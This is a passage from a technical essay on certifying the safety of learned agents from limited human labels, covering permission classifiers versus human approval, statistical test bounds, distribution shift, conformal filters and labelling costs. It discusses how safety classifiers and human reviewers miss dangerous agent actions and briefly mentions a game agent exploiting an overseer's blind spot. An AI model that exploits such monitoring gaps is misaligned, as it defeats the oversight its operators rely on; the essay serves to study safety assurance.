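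The alternative to the classifier is a person approving each request. Anthropic paid 1,053 people to do programming work in a test environment and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful in real work. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

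Auto mode became the default for most individual users and small teams in August 2026, but Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice doesn't conflict with the study, because a person who reviews a few important commands is in a very different position from one who has just approved fifty harmless ones.

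## The risk that remains in unlabelled states

The risk that remains after labelling depends on what the agent does next, just as tests of Claude Code's classifier showed that its miss rate depends on the work the agent is doing. Residual risk is the probability that a policy still does something unsafe after the designer has used all the labels. Coverage is how well the labelled set represents the states that a given policy would visit. Both depend on the policy as well as the labelled set, so the labelled set alone isn't enough to tell how safe it makes the robot.

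Suppose the cleaning robot spends its first week in cells 0 to 4. Its owner labels 3,000 of its pictures from there, and "forward" is safe in all of them. A classifier trained on these labels may well classify "forward" as safe everywhere. The residual risk is low if the robot keeps moving between cells 0 and 4, where the labels cover its behaviour well, but the robot falls if it heads for the pile of dirt and relies on the classifier in cell 7. In both cases the classifier is right about all 3,000 labelled pictures. Eighty pictures, ten from each of cells 0 to 7, would cover the trip to the pile better.

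### What a clean test proves

The simplest case is a policy that will not change. The designer fixes the policy and the classifier, lets the robot run, draws $n$ independent test cases from its behaviour, and has the labeller check each one. Suppose the labeller finds no missed danger. If the true rate of missed dangers is $p$, a test this clean happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

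$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Saying that the rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above $3/n$, fewer than one test in twenty would come out clean.

Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure. After 100 operations without one, a surgeon can rule out only rates above 3%, with 95% confidence. The paper credits the formula to Hanley and gives it for more than 30 cases. For other confidence levels, the 3 in $3/n$ becomes $\ln(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error, so 99% confidence takes 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* presents a formula for small medical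 trials that also lets the confidence level vary. One missed danger among the $n$ cases raises the 95% limit to about $4.7/n$.

If the robot misses no dangers in 3,000 test cases, its rate of missed dangers is below 0.1% per step. An episode may have 100 steps, and the chance of at least one missed danger in an episode is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so the test only shows that this chance is below about 10%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million per step takes about 3 million test cases with no missed dangers, and that still allows a missed danger in one episode out of 10,000.

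#### Why episodes are the better unit

These calculations assume independent cases, for example one random step from each of 3,000 episodes. Steps within an episode can be correlated, so 30 episodes of 100 steps should not be counted as 3,000 independent cases. Suppose the owner leaves a cable in the hall on one day in twenty, and on those days the robot drives over it in 40 of its 100 steps. The true rate is then 2% per step. But 30 episodes on different days will all miss the cable with probability $0.95^{30}$, or 21%. The designer would then see 3,000 clean steps and report a limit of 0.1%, a twentieth of the true rate.

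The remedy is to count whole episodes, treating an episode as failed if any step in it was unsafe. The resulting limit holds however the steps within an episode depend on each other. The 30 clean episodes give a limit of about 10% per episode, which is valid but not very useful. With 3,000 clean episodes, the limit is 0.1% per episode, a hundred times lower than if the labeller had checked only one step from each. The labeller has to check 300,000 steps to reach this limit, but the robot doesn't have to run any longer.

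*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) also treats each trajectory as one case. If $k$ of $N$ trajectories fail, it sets the failure probability at $(k+1)/(N+1)$. For 3,000 trajectories with no failures, this is 0.03%, a third of the limit above. Averaged over many repetitions of the test, $(k+1)/(N+1)$ is at least the true failure rate, but it can be well below that rate in a single lucky test. The $3/n$ limit is higher because it allows for luck in the one test the designer ran.

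### When the policy changes

A clean test applies only to the policy that took it. Suppose the robot then trains further while the classifier stays the same. Let $d_{\text{old}}(s)$ be the share of steps that the tested policy spends in situation $s$ (a state together with the action taken there), let $d_{\text{new}}(s)$ be the same for the new policy, and let $m(s)$ be the chance of a missed danger in that situation. If the new policy is never in any situation more than $C$ times as often as the old one, then

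$$\sum_s d_{\text{new}}(s)\,m(s) \;\le\; C\sum_s d_{\text{old}}(s)\,m(s) \;\le\; \frac{3C}{n}.$$

For example, suppose the tested policy tries to go forward from cell 7 in 1% of its steps, and the classifier's only mistake is to allow this in one picture out of ten, when the light is poor. The rate of missed dangers is then 0.1% per step, just low enough that 3,000 test cases could contain none. The new policy has learned that there is dirt near the stairs and tries to go forward from cell 7 in 20% of its steps, so $C$ is 20 and the rate rises to 2%, assuming someone catches the robot and puts it back each time. The new risk is exactly 20 times the old one because all the classifier's mistakes are in the situation that became more common. If they had been in cell 2, the new policy might have been safer than the old one. But the designer doesn't know where the mistakes are, so the only safe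 assumption is the factor of 20.

A limit of 2% per step is useless for an episode of 100 steps, because the limits add up to 200%. Bringing it back to 0.1% per step takes 60,000 clean cases from the old policy or 3,000 from the new one. If the new policy reaches states the old one never visited, no value of $C$ is large enough, and even a billion clean labels from the old policy put no limit on the risk there. The safety proof for RLSF therefore has to assume that every state-action pair appears in the feedback.

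#### Limiting the change in advance

A designer can also use the argument in reverse, by deciding how much risk is acceptable and then working out how far the policy may change. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a safe policy $\pi_0$ and a new policy $\pi$ that has learned to earn more reward. They combine the two into

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi(a\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big),$$

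where $x$ is the situation the agent faces and $\beta$ limits the departure from the safe policy. Suppose the safe policy goes through a doorway 1% of the time and otherwise turns back, and the new one goes through half the time. With $\beta = 5$, the formula cuts the doorway's share from 50% to 5% and leaves turning back at 50%. After rescaling so that the two add up to 100%, the robot goes through the doorway about 9% of the time.

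To choose $\beta$, the algorithm starts with a value that keeps the combined policy close to the safe policy, then raises it gradually. At each value it estimates the risk from the safe policy's records, giving more weight to actions that the combined policy would take more often than the safe policy. It also adds an allowance for the worst possible result in the next case. It stops before the estimate exceeds the user's risk limit. Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss then stays within this limit, apart from a term that depends on how much one record can change the chosen $\beta$. The proof uses exact weights, but these take too much computation, so the working version approximates them.

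In a test on designing sequences of symbols, a stand-in for designing biological molecules, the uncontrolled policy ended up producing invalid sequences more than 80% of the time. The method kept this rate under control, and moderate limits slightly improved the best designs because fewer attempts were wasted. But an invalid sequence only wastes an attempt, which is less serious than a fall down the stairs.

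The method limits the probabilities of actions, which the agent knows, and assumes that the situations it faces keep coming from the same distribution. But a robot's situations depend on its earlier actions. If a new policy is up to 1.05 times as likely as the old one to choose each action, a sequence of 100 actions can be up to $1.05^{100}$, or about 130, times as likely. So even a tight limit on each action can allow a large $C$ for states late in an episode.

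Even a change meant to improve safety can take a policy into states its labels don't cover. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, simulated a small four-rotor drone whose flight planner didn't know where the obstacles were. It crashed in 52% of flights. From 25 crashes, they marked out a region of suspect states and made the planner avoid it. The drone still crashed in 32% of flights, now at the corners of the obstacles, outside the marked region. Crashes fell to 14% when they instead left the original planner in charge until its plan was about to enter the region, then switched to a backup that steered towards earlier safe flights.

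### Filling the gaps between labels

All of these limits rely on counting cases from the policy itself or from one much like it. A designer who knows that safety varies smoothly can use the spacing of the labels instead, as the corridor robot did when it used one distance reading to certify the next five cells.

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, apply this to machines whose mechanics are already known. A control barrier function $h$ gives each state a number that is positive inside a safe region and negative just outside it. In every state of the region, the machine must also have some control input $u$ that satisfies

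$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. If $\alpha(h)=h$, for instance, then $h$ may fall by 1 per second when it stands at 1, but only by 0.1 per second when it stands at 0.1. The closer the machine comes to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, so it never crosses.

The labels are states from an expert's safe runs, along with the control inputs that the expert used. Training requires $h$ to be at least some margin $\gamma$ at each of these states. Suppose $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and every state in the region lies within $\epsilon$ of a labelled state $x_i$. Then

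$$h(x)\;\ge\;h(x_i)-L\epsilon\;\ge\;\gamma-L\epsilon,$$

which is not negative if $\epsilon\le\gamma/L$. The same reasoning shows that $h$ is negative throughout a layer around the region, where a computer can generate the sample points, and that the condition on $dh/dt$ holds between the expert's states as well as at them. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021) uses the same proof for the surrounding layer.

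In a two-dimensional example, Robey and colleagues used a margin of 0.1 and a spacing of 0.0167, so $h$ could change by up to 6 per unit of distance. For the surrounding layer, they used a margin of 0.3 and a spacing of 0.033, which allowed up to 9. After training, they calculated how steep $h$ was at each sample point and confirmed that it met the conditions.

Here $L$ belongs to a function that the designer has trained and can examine. This is an advantage over SafeOpt and its relatives, which need to know how fast the real safety function changes. But a positive $h$ between two labelled states doesn't make the gap safe. The proof assumes that everything within $\epsilon$ of an expert's state is truly safe. If the expert drove past a cable on either side and the cable is narrower than the gap, $h$ can be smooth and positive across the cable.

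The number of labels is another obstacle. Covering a space that is $r$ across with points $\epsilon$ apart takes on the order of $(r/\epsilon)^d$ points, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With ten points along each dimension:

| What the state contains | Dimensions | Points needed |
|---|---|---|
| Position along a corridor | 1 | 10 |
| Position in a room | 2 | 100 |
| Positions and headings of two aircraft | 6 | 1 million |
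| A compressed camera image of 20 numbers | 20 | 100 billion billion |

Robey and colleagues also learned a barrier function for a pair of aircraft. They point out that an expert uses only a small part of the whole space, which means far fewer points may be enough. But the certificate then covers only states near the expert's path, and a robot that goes elsewhere needs more labels.

### Certificates that use only ranks

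Conformal prediction is a statistical method that assumes only that the labelled cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. It needs neither smoothness nor an accurate classifier. If 99 labelled dangers and one new danger each have a score, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. A filter that blocks everything scoring at least as high as the second-lowest labelled danger will therefore miss the new one at most 2% of the time. If the scores are poor, the filter will block many safe actions, but the 2% limit on missed dangers still holds.

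Feldman and colleagues built their region of suspect states from $N$ recorded failures. They measured the distance from each failure to the nearest other failure. To miss at most a share $\epsilon$ of future failures, they took the $k$-th smallest of these distances as a radius, with $k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$. They issued a warning whenever the drone came within that radius of a recorded failure. With 25 failures and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the radius is the 21st smallest distance. A policy that crashes in 52% of flights then crashes without a warning in at most 0.2 × 52%, or about 10%, of flights.

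Each flight contributes only the state in which it failed, so the dependence between steps does not cause a problem. However, the method needs failures to work from. With $N$ failures, the lowest limit it can enforce is $1/(N+1)$, which is 3.8% for 25 failures, and a limit of 0.1% requires 999. A designer can collect these in a simulator, but this will take a long time if the policy rarely fails.

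In a test with human labels, one of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss it. The average miss rate stayed within the limit whichever way Feldman and colleagues compressed the images, but the number of false alarms varied with the compression method.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) likewise sets the threshold of its safety filter using only the actions that led a robot to spill a bottle. The limit therefore applies to missed dangers rather than overall accuracy, which is a poor guide to safety.

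#### Adjusting the threshold as the robot runs

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, deal with dependent steps differently. Their filter hands control to a learned safe policy when the predicted safety of the next action, less a margin for error, is too low. After each step, it compares its last prediction with the new observation and updates an internal error allowance $\alpha_t$ by

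$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if safety turned out worse than the margin allowed for and 0 otherwise. With a target $\alpha$ of 10%, one error lowers the allowance by $0.9\lambda$, and it takes nine steps without an error to bring it back. A lower allowance means a wider margin, so the filter becomes more cautious after mistakes.

The share of errors approaches the target over time, even if the steps depend on each other and conditions change. In simulated driving, the filter led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold did, especially in unfamiliar conditions. But the guarantee doesn't limit when the errors happen. With a 10% target, a thousand steps allow about a hundred errors, and all of them could happen at the top of the stairs. The errors counted are also wrong predictions by a learned measure of safety, which may not match real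 harm. Huriot and colleagues therefore call their guarantee soft. It suits a car that can recover after drifting too close to the kerb better than a robot that wouldn't survive a fall.

### A certificate for the training data

The version of *Certified Safety Curation* described earlier trains its filter on 200 labels of whether a trajectory went over its cost budget. The main version instead trains its filter, a network that scores whole trajectories, on a labeller's choices of the safer of two short clips. It uses the 200 labels, on randomly chosen trajectories, to set a score threshold and certify the trajectories above it. A policy then learns by imitating only those trajectories.

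The procedure starts with the top 15% of scores and tests the hypothesis that more than a quarter of those trajectories are unsafe. If it rejects the hypothesis at the 10% level, it lowers the threshold and tests again, stopping at the first failure. About 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories should fall in the top 15%. If a quarter of the selection were unsafe, a sample of 30 would contain four or fewer unsafe trajectories just under 10% of the time, so the first test passes only if at most four of the 30 are unsafe.

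The procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection that is more than a quarter unsafe. In tests with 2,000 random draws per setting, it issued false certificates in at most 7.8% of draws in any setting. These percentages include draws where the procedure refused to certify, so they can be low even when most of the certificates it issues are false. On Ant, a task with a simulated four-legged robot, it certified a selection in fewer than 1% of draws, and every one of those certificates was false. The chance that a given certificate is false is at most 10% divided by the fraction of draws in which the procedure certifies, or 20% if it certifies half the time.

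The procedure issued certificates for four of fifteen standard tasks. On the others, it fell back on a cautious selection and marked that selection as uncertified. Policies trained on the selections kept their average cost within budget on twelve tasks. When the researchers asked for no more than 5% unsafe trajectories instead of 25%, the procedure issued no certificates.

A valid certificate covers the recordings, not the policy that imitates them. On the Swimmer task, 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well within the limit, but the resulting policy had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Policies that imitated only safe trajectories still went over budget on three of twenty tasks. An imitating policy makes small mistakes that take it to states the recordings don't show, so its $C$ can be large even when all its training data are safe.

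Someone has to run a policy to find out how safe it is. The researchers ran theirs and, pooling episodes from all fifteen tasks, put the probability of going over budget at 22.4%, compared with 62.7% for policies that imitated every recording. The certificate for the data is still useful because it is available before anyone runs a policy and because other learning algorithms can use the same selection. All the labels came from the benchmark's cost function, not from people.

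### What an average can hide

Most of these certificates limit an average over many cases, and a low average can hide a dangerous exception. Mootz and colleagues measured how large the exception can be in their navigation task, where a ball had to avoid the walls of a maze and one block that the world model's compressed image left out. They took one dangerous case from each of 598 episodes and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score, for a limit of 2%.

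| Filter's source of information | All dangers missed | Dangers caused by the block missed |
|---|---|---|
| World model's compressed image | 1.8% | 15.3% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% |

All three filters miss about as many dangers as the limit allows, but the first is about five times as likely as the last to miss a danger from the block. The overall figure doesn't show this difference. The calibration cases also came from random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the limit to actions a planner would choose.

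*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem with medical predictions. A doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. Earlier work had already shown that, without further assumptions, only predictions too vague to be useful can guarantee 95% accuracy for each individual patient. This is because the next patient might differ sharply from all the previous ones, however many the doctor has seen. A robot filter that met the same standard would have to refuse almost everything.

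Requiring accuracy in every group above a certain size is not much better. If a group makes up a share $\delta$ of all cases and the overall miss rate is at most $p$, the group's own miss rate can be as high as $p/\delta$. With 3,000 clean test cases, $p$ is 0.1%, so the limit is 1% for a type of situation that makes up 10% of the robot's steps, 10% for one that makes up 1%, and 100% for one that makes up 0.1%. The factor $1/\delta$ is the density ratio $C$ for a policy that spends all its time in the group. Barber and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the data, no method can do essentially better for every possible group at once. To be 95% accurate in every group that makes up a tenth of the population, a method has to be about as cautious as one that is 99.5% accurate overall.

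One way around this is to protect fewer groups. Barber and colleagues show that useful guarantees are possible for a limited collection, such as groups of similar patients, with a penalty that depends on the collection's VC dimension. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) continues work on guarantees that fall between an overall average and a promise for every case. The owner of the cleaning robot could list stairs, cords and pets as separate hazards and test each one, but, as with staged hazards, she can only test the ones she has thought of.

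A warning system may not need many examples of each hazard. Feldman and colleagues varied how often a drone started in each half of a room, which changed the obstacles it tended to hit. A system trained on flights from one half missed many crashes when flights started in the other. When a quarter of the training flights came from that other half, the miss rate stayed near the 5% target for every mixture of starting points they tested. However, the system had only two main groups of obstacles to learn, and a house has many more kinds of hazard.

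Prinster and colleagues regard guarantees on average risk as the natural kind for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, though less informative about a particular action. If the robot meets an unlabelled cellar door in one episode out of 10,000, the door adds at most 0.01 percentage points to its risk per episode, even if it falls every time. For an owner deciding whether to buy the robot, the average risk may be all that matters. This argument fails if one hazard is far worse than the rest, or if the robot starts to visit the rare state more often, as the *Road Runner* agent did when it found the Blocker's blind spot.

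A guarantee for every state needs an assumption about the unlabelled states. The certified policies in $\Pi(D)$ have such a guarantee, and it is certain if its assumptions hold. But the existing labels can't confirm those assumptions, as the cable across cell 5 showed.

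## How many labels safety takes and what they cost

A robot that asked about every state it met would need no assumptions about unlabelled states, but its owner wants it to ask less often as it learns. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that if an agent's rate of asking falls to zero, then in the worst case the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the person it asks would never cause one.

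### Why rare questions can fail

In this model, an agent meets $T$ situations in sequence. In each, it either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows it the action they would take. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent never observes these probabilities, and their product over all $T$ steps is the chance of completing the run without catastrophe. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. A regret of 1 means the mentor would certainly have avoided catastrophe and the agent certainly won't.

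The proof constructs a problem that no agent can solve if it rarely asks the labeller. The situations are random points on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a small risk that is highest in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. A separate coin toss decides which action is safe in each section, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer about another. Each action's risk still changes continuously along the line, because both actions are safe at every edge.

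Suppose there are 10,000 sections, the risk changes by at most 1 per unit of length, and the agent asks 1,000 times in a million steps. The wrong action then has a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. The agent can query at most a tenth of the sections, so it has to guess in about 900,000 steps and is wrong in about half of them. The mentor is certain to get through the million steps, while the agent's chance of getting through its 450,000 wrong actions is roughly $e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000}$, or 1 in 77,000.

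There must be more sections than queries, but not too many more. With 1,000 sections, the agent could ask once in each. With a million, each section would be so narrow that even an agent that was always wrong would get through with a probability of at least $e^{-1/2}$, or 61%. Plaut and colleagues choose a number that grows faster than the queries but more slowly than $T$, which is possible whenever the rate of asking falls to zero. The worst-case regret then approaches 1 as $T$ grows, even if the agent knows in advance which situations it will meet.

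The mentor shows an action, whereas the labellers in earlier sections say whether a state or action is safe. This makes little difference when there are two actions and only one is right, because a label on either action reveals what the mentor would do. The limit therefore applies to labels on actions as well. With many actions, a single demonstration gives the robot a safe one, while a robot that asks about one action at a time may get several "unsafe" labels before it finds one. But a demonstration doesn't show whether the other actions are unsafe, and one of those may yield more reward.

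Yes-or-no labels also have a weakness here that demonstrations don't. A labeller who calls an action safe whenever its risk is below 1 in 10,000 would approve both actions in every section above. A robot that chose freely between them would almost certainly cause a catastrophe within a million steps.

The agent in the theorem, however, has no fallback policy. If standing still were safe everywhere, a robot could stand still in every section it hadn't asked about, as certified policies require. It would get through the run unharmed but do nothing in nine sections out of ten.

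### Following a learned policy and asking about the unfamiliar

The agent fails in this construction because each new section can require a different action. The class of policies the construction needs has a VC dimension equal to the number of sections, which grows without limit. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of finite VC dimension and that the situations aren't too concentrated in any small region. If an opponent can choose each situation to make the agent err, they instead need the class to have finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that counts how many mistakes such an opponent can force. The Littlestone dimension is infinite even for thresholds on a continuous line, whose VC dimension is 1.

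They also assume that knowledge carries over between similar situations. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a nearby situation, the extra risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Replace the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and give every policy on the list the same weight.
2. At a small share of steps, picked at random, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
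3. At the other steps, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights and see which action it proposes.
4. Before acting, find the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor showed that same action. If it is farther away than a set radius, ask the mentor. Otherwise, take the action.

The random checks limit how many mistakes the agent makes. The radius limits how much each mistake can add to the risk, because an action that was right in a very similar situation can be only slightly wrong in the current one. In a one-dimensional problem with a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem's settings allow about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 1 in 10,000 to the risk. The agent is therefore at most about 1 percentage point more likely than the mentor to cause a catastrophe. The agent makes 100,000 queries by asking at random in one step out of ten, and about 10,000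 more in unfamiliar situations.

If a situation has $d$ dimensions, the regret and the number of queries grow roughly as

$$\text{regret}\sim T^{-1/(2d+1)},\qquad \text{queries}\sim T^{(4d+1)/(4d+2)}.$$

In one dimension, regret falls as $T^{-1/3}$ with $T^{5/6}$ queries. In ten dimensions, it falls as $T^{-1/21}$ with $T^{41/42}$ queries. Over a million steps, the ten-dimensional agent makes about 720,000 queries, and the formula limits its extra risk only to about 52 percentage points. The fraction of steps on which it queries tends to zero, but takes $10^{42}$ steps to fall to one in ten.

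The risk doesn't fall during a run. An agent that expects a longer run uses a smaller radius from the start, so its total risk can be lower despite the extra steps. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so if the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent inherits that chance.

### An agent that has a task and can't start again

So far, the agent's actions haven't affected which situations it meets, and its only aim has been safety. In their 2025 paper on the "Heaven or Hell" problem, Plaut and colleagues extend the method to an agent whose actions determine what it meets next. This agent must also earn reward, and nobody resets it after an error.

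The agent can earn less than the mentor by ending up in worse states or by choosing worse actions in the states it is in. The proof treats drifting into states the mentor would have avoided as a kind of catastrophe, so an algorithm guaranteed to avoid every kind of catastrophe almost as well as the mentor also stays in states almost as good as the mentor's. With rewards between 0 and 1, its total shortfall is at most about $T$ times the extra risk of catastrophe.

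The newer algorithm takes advantage of the fact that the mentor's own policy is in the class, so the agent can learn more from each random check. It needs about $T^{(2d+1)/(2d+2)}$ queries. For a million steps, again without constants and logarithms, the two algorithms compare like this:

| Goal | Dimensions | Limit on extra risk | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid catastrophe | 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
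| Avoid catastrophe | 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |
| Avoid catastrophe and earn reward | 1 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
| Avoid catastrophe and earn reward | 10 | 0.53 | 534,000 |

The newer settings use the improvement to reduce the number of queries, but they give a slightly weaker limit on risk. With 100,000 queries in one dimension, the extra risk would fall to about 0.0001 under the same formulas.

Plaut and colleagues concede that with many dimensions their bounds are "only barely sublinear", and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to measure the distance between situations exactly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one. They trace the exponent to the number of queries needed to cover a space with many dimensions. Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for environments in which an agent can recover from every error,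 so the large number of queries doesn't seem to come from irreversibility. Existing recordings of safe behaviour could help, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with its own queries. SABRE's label count grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, but it has a known fallback and starts afresh after each episode.

### What a label costs in human time

A theorem counts every query as one, but some labels take a person far longer to produce than others. Saunders and colleagues estimate how long a person has to block an agent's catastrophic actions before a classifier can take over. The total is the time per observation multiplied by the number of observations. Since the classifier needs a certain number of catastrophic examples, and the person has to watch a lot of harmless play to see each one, the total becomes

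$$C = t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs.

In *Pong*, where the classifier only had to learn that the paddle mustn't go too low, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which multiply to 15,936 seconds, or a little over four hours. But after 200,000 frames the agent had learned to keep out of the forbidden zone, and $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the person had started with an agent that was already this careful, the same 120 examples of danger would have taken 110 days of watching without a break, or 22 hours per example instead of about two minutes.

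The safer an agent becomes, therefore, the longer it takes to label its remaining dangers. Faster learning can add to the labelling time, because the agent stops producing dangerous examples sooner. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person needs at least about a tenth of a second per observation, and even at that speed the 110 days would only shrink to two weeks. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, they suggest, an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges it could fall from, and a person would need at least a year to watch them.

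Collecting dangerous examples takes less human effort early on, while the agent is still clumsy and someone is there to block it. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that explore aggressively at first, or training an agent in a simulator to seek out catastrophes. The low-reward clips in ReQueST serve the same purpose. A person could also take breaks while the agent is far from any danger. If the owner of the cleaning robot knows that the stairs are the only hazard, she doesn't need to watch it in cells 0 to 4.

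Testing a classifier takes time too. Showing a miss rate below one in a million requires 3 million test cases, which would take 28 days of uninterrupted work to label at 0.8 seconds each.

Most labels take longer than 0.8 seconds. *Can AI be Easy?* (2026), which tests small learning programs on software engineering problems, reports that experts often need hours to label a few cases, so researchers in that field can often collect only a few dozen labels. Labellers may also need training before their answers are reliable. For *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), three researchers judged whether a car's planned path created an additional threat. The two who didn't know the full definitions at first gave noisier answers, similar to those of people outside the research team. The paper recommends training labellers with examples that show how strict to be, and checking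 their consistency before collecting the final labels. This preparation takes the same effort however many labels are collected, so it adds the most effort per label when there are few.

### When the next label stops paying for itself

If labels cost something and so do mistakes, there is a best time to stop. Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn (2007), in *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling*, add the two costs together. Let $c$ be the price of a label, $r(n)$ the chance that a decision is wrong after $n$ labels, and $L$ the loss if every decision were wrong. The designer then chooses $n$ to minimise

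$$c\,n + L\,r(n).$$

In this formula $L$ is a sum of money, not a Lipschitz constant. Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021), in *Hitting the Target*, make the loss easier to estimate by writing it as the cost of one mistake times the number of decisions the classifier will make in its lifetime. If a fall does \$1,000 of damage and the robot will decide 1,000 times whether to go forward at the top of the stairs, $L$ is \$1 million. In this example, a label costs \$1.

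Suppose the risk falls as $3/n$. The total cost is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$c-\frac{3L}{n^2}=0,\qquad n=\sqrt{\frac{3L}{c}}\approx 1{,}700.$$

The labels then cost about \$1,700, and the expected damage is also about \$1,700. If the risk falls as $e^{-n/3}$ instead, the same step gives

$$c-\frac{L}{3}e^{-n/3}=0,\qquad n=3\ln\frac{L}{3c}\approx 38,$$

and the expected damage that remains is only \$3. The table adds a slower curve, $1/\sqrt{n}$.

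| Risk after $n$ labels | Best $n$ | Labels plus expected damage | Best $n$ if mistakes cost 100 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 6,300 | \$18,900 | 136,000 |
| $3/n$ | 1,700 | \$3,500 | 17,000 |
| $e^{-n/3}$ | 38 | \$41 | 52 |

The shape of the curve matters much more than the price of a label. A designer on the exponential curve can guard against a hundredfold increase in the damage with 14 extra labels. On the $3/n$ curve, a designer who can afford only 38 labels has to accept a risk of about 8% per decision.

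If nothing could make up for a fall, $L$ is infinite, and the designer would keep buying labels forever on all three curves. A designer who means "never" literally has to restrict the robot to certified policies, so that missing labels reduce reward instead of causing harm. The same comparison then applies to the reward. In the corridor with labels in cells 2 and 9, the best certified return is 3, and a "safe" label for cell 6 raises it to 11. That label adds 8 per episode for as long as the robot cleans there, and further labels add nothing.

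### Which curve to expect

The exponential curve above halves the risk about every two labels. The robot that used binary search to look for the top of the stairs did even better, because every answer excluded half of the remaining rules. Such results require that the learner chooses its own questions, the answers are correct, the true rule is in the class, and each answer settles a good share of the remaining uncertainty. The last condition fails when a hazard could be anywhere, as with a short cable. *Activized Learning* describes a class as learnable at an exponential rate if the number of labels grows only as a power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the remaining error.

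With $n$ random labels, the risk is something like $3/n$, provided the labels are correct and the true rule is in the class. A learner that chose its questions well may have reached a very low risk after 38 labels, but a designer still needs about $3/r$ random test cases to demonstrate a risk of $r$.

*A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) describes a result by Hanneke on active learning with correct labels. For any class with a finite VC dimension, some active learner's error eventually falls faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of labels. Passive learners can't do this in general. However, theorists call the label counts in such results unverifiable, because the learner may reach a low error without being able to tell that it has. This makes the result less useful to a designer who has to decide when a robot may go near the stairs.

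If some labels or the class are wrong, a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ is more realistic. Choosing questions can still help, but *Rates of convergence in active learning* notes that earlier guarantees for learning with arbitrary noise gave at most a constant-factor reduction in labels in the long run. It gives conditions on the noise under which the reduction is larger. The risk may also level off above zero. If it levels off at 0.1%, the robot in the example above will do an expected \$1,000 of damage however many labels its owner buys.

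In practice the saving can be modest. *TRACE* (2026) tests a classifier that identifies the causes of failures in systems run jointly by people and AI controllers. When the learner picked the records it was least certain about, it needed 300 labelled records to reach a score that took 400 randomly chosen ones. After that, the scores from the two methods converged. The 25% saving is useful but much smaller than a reduction from 1,700 labels to 38.

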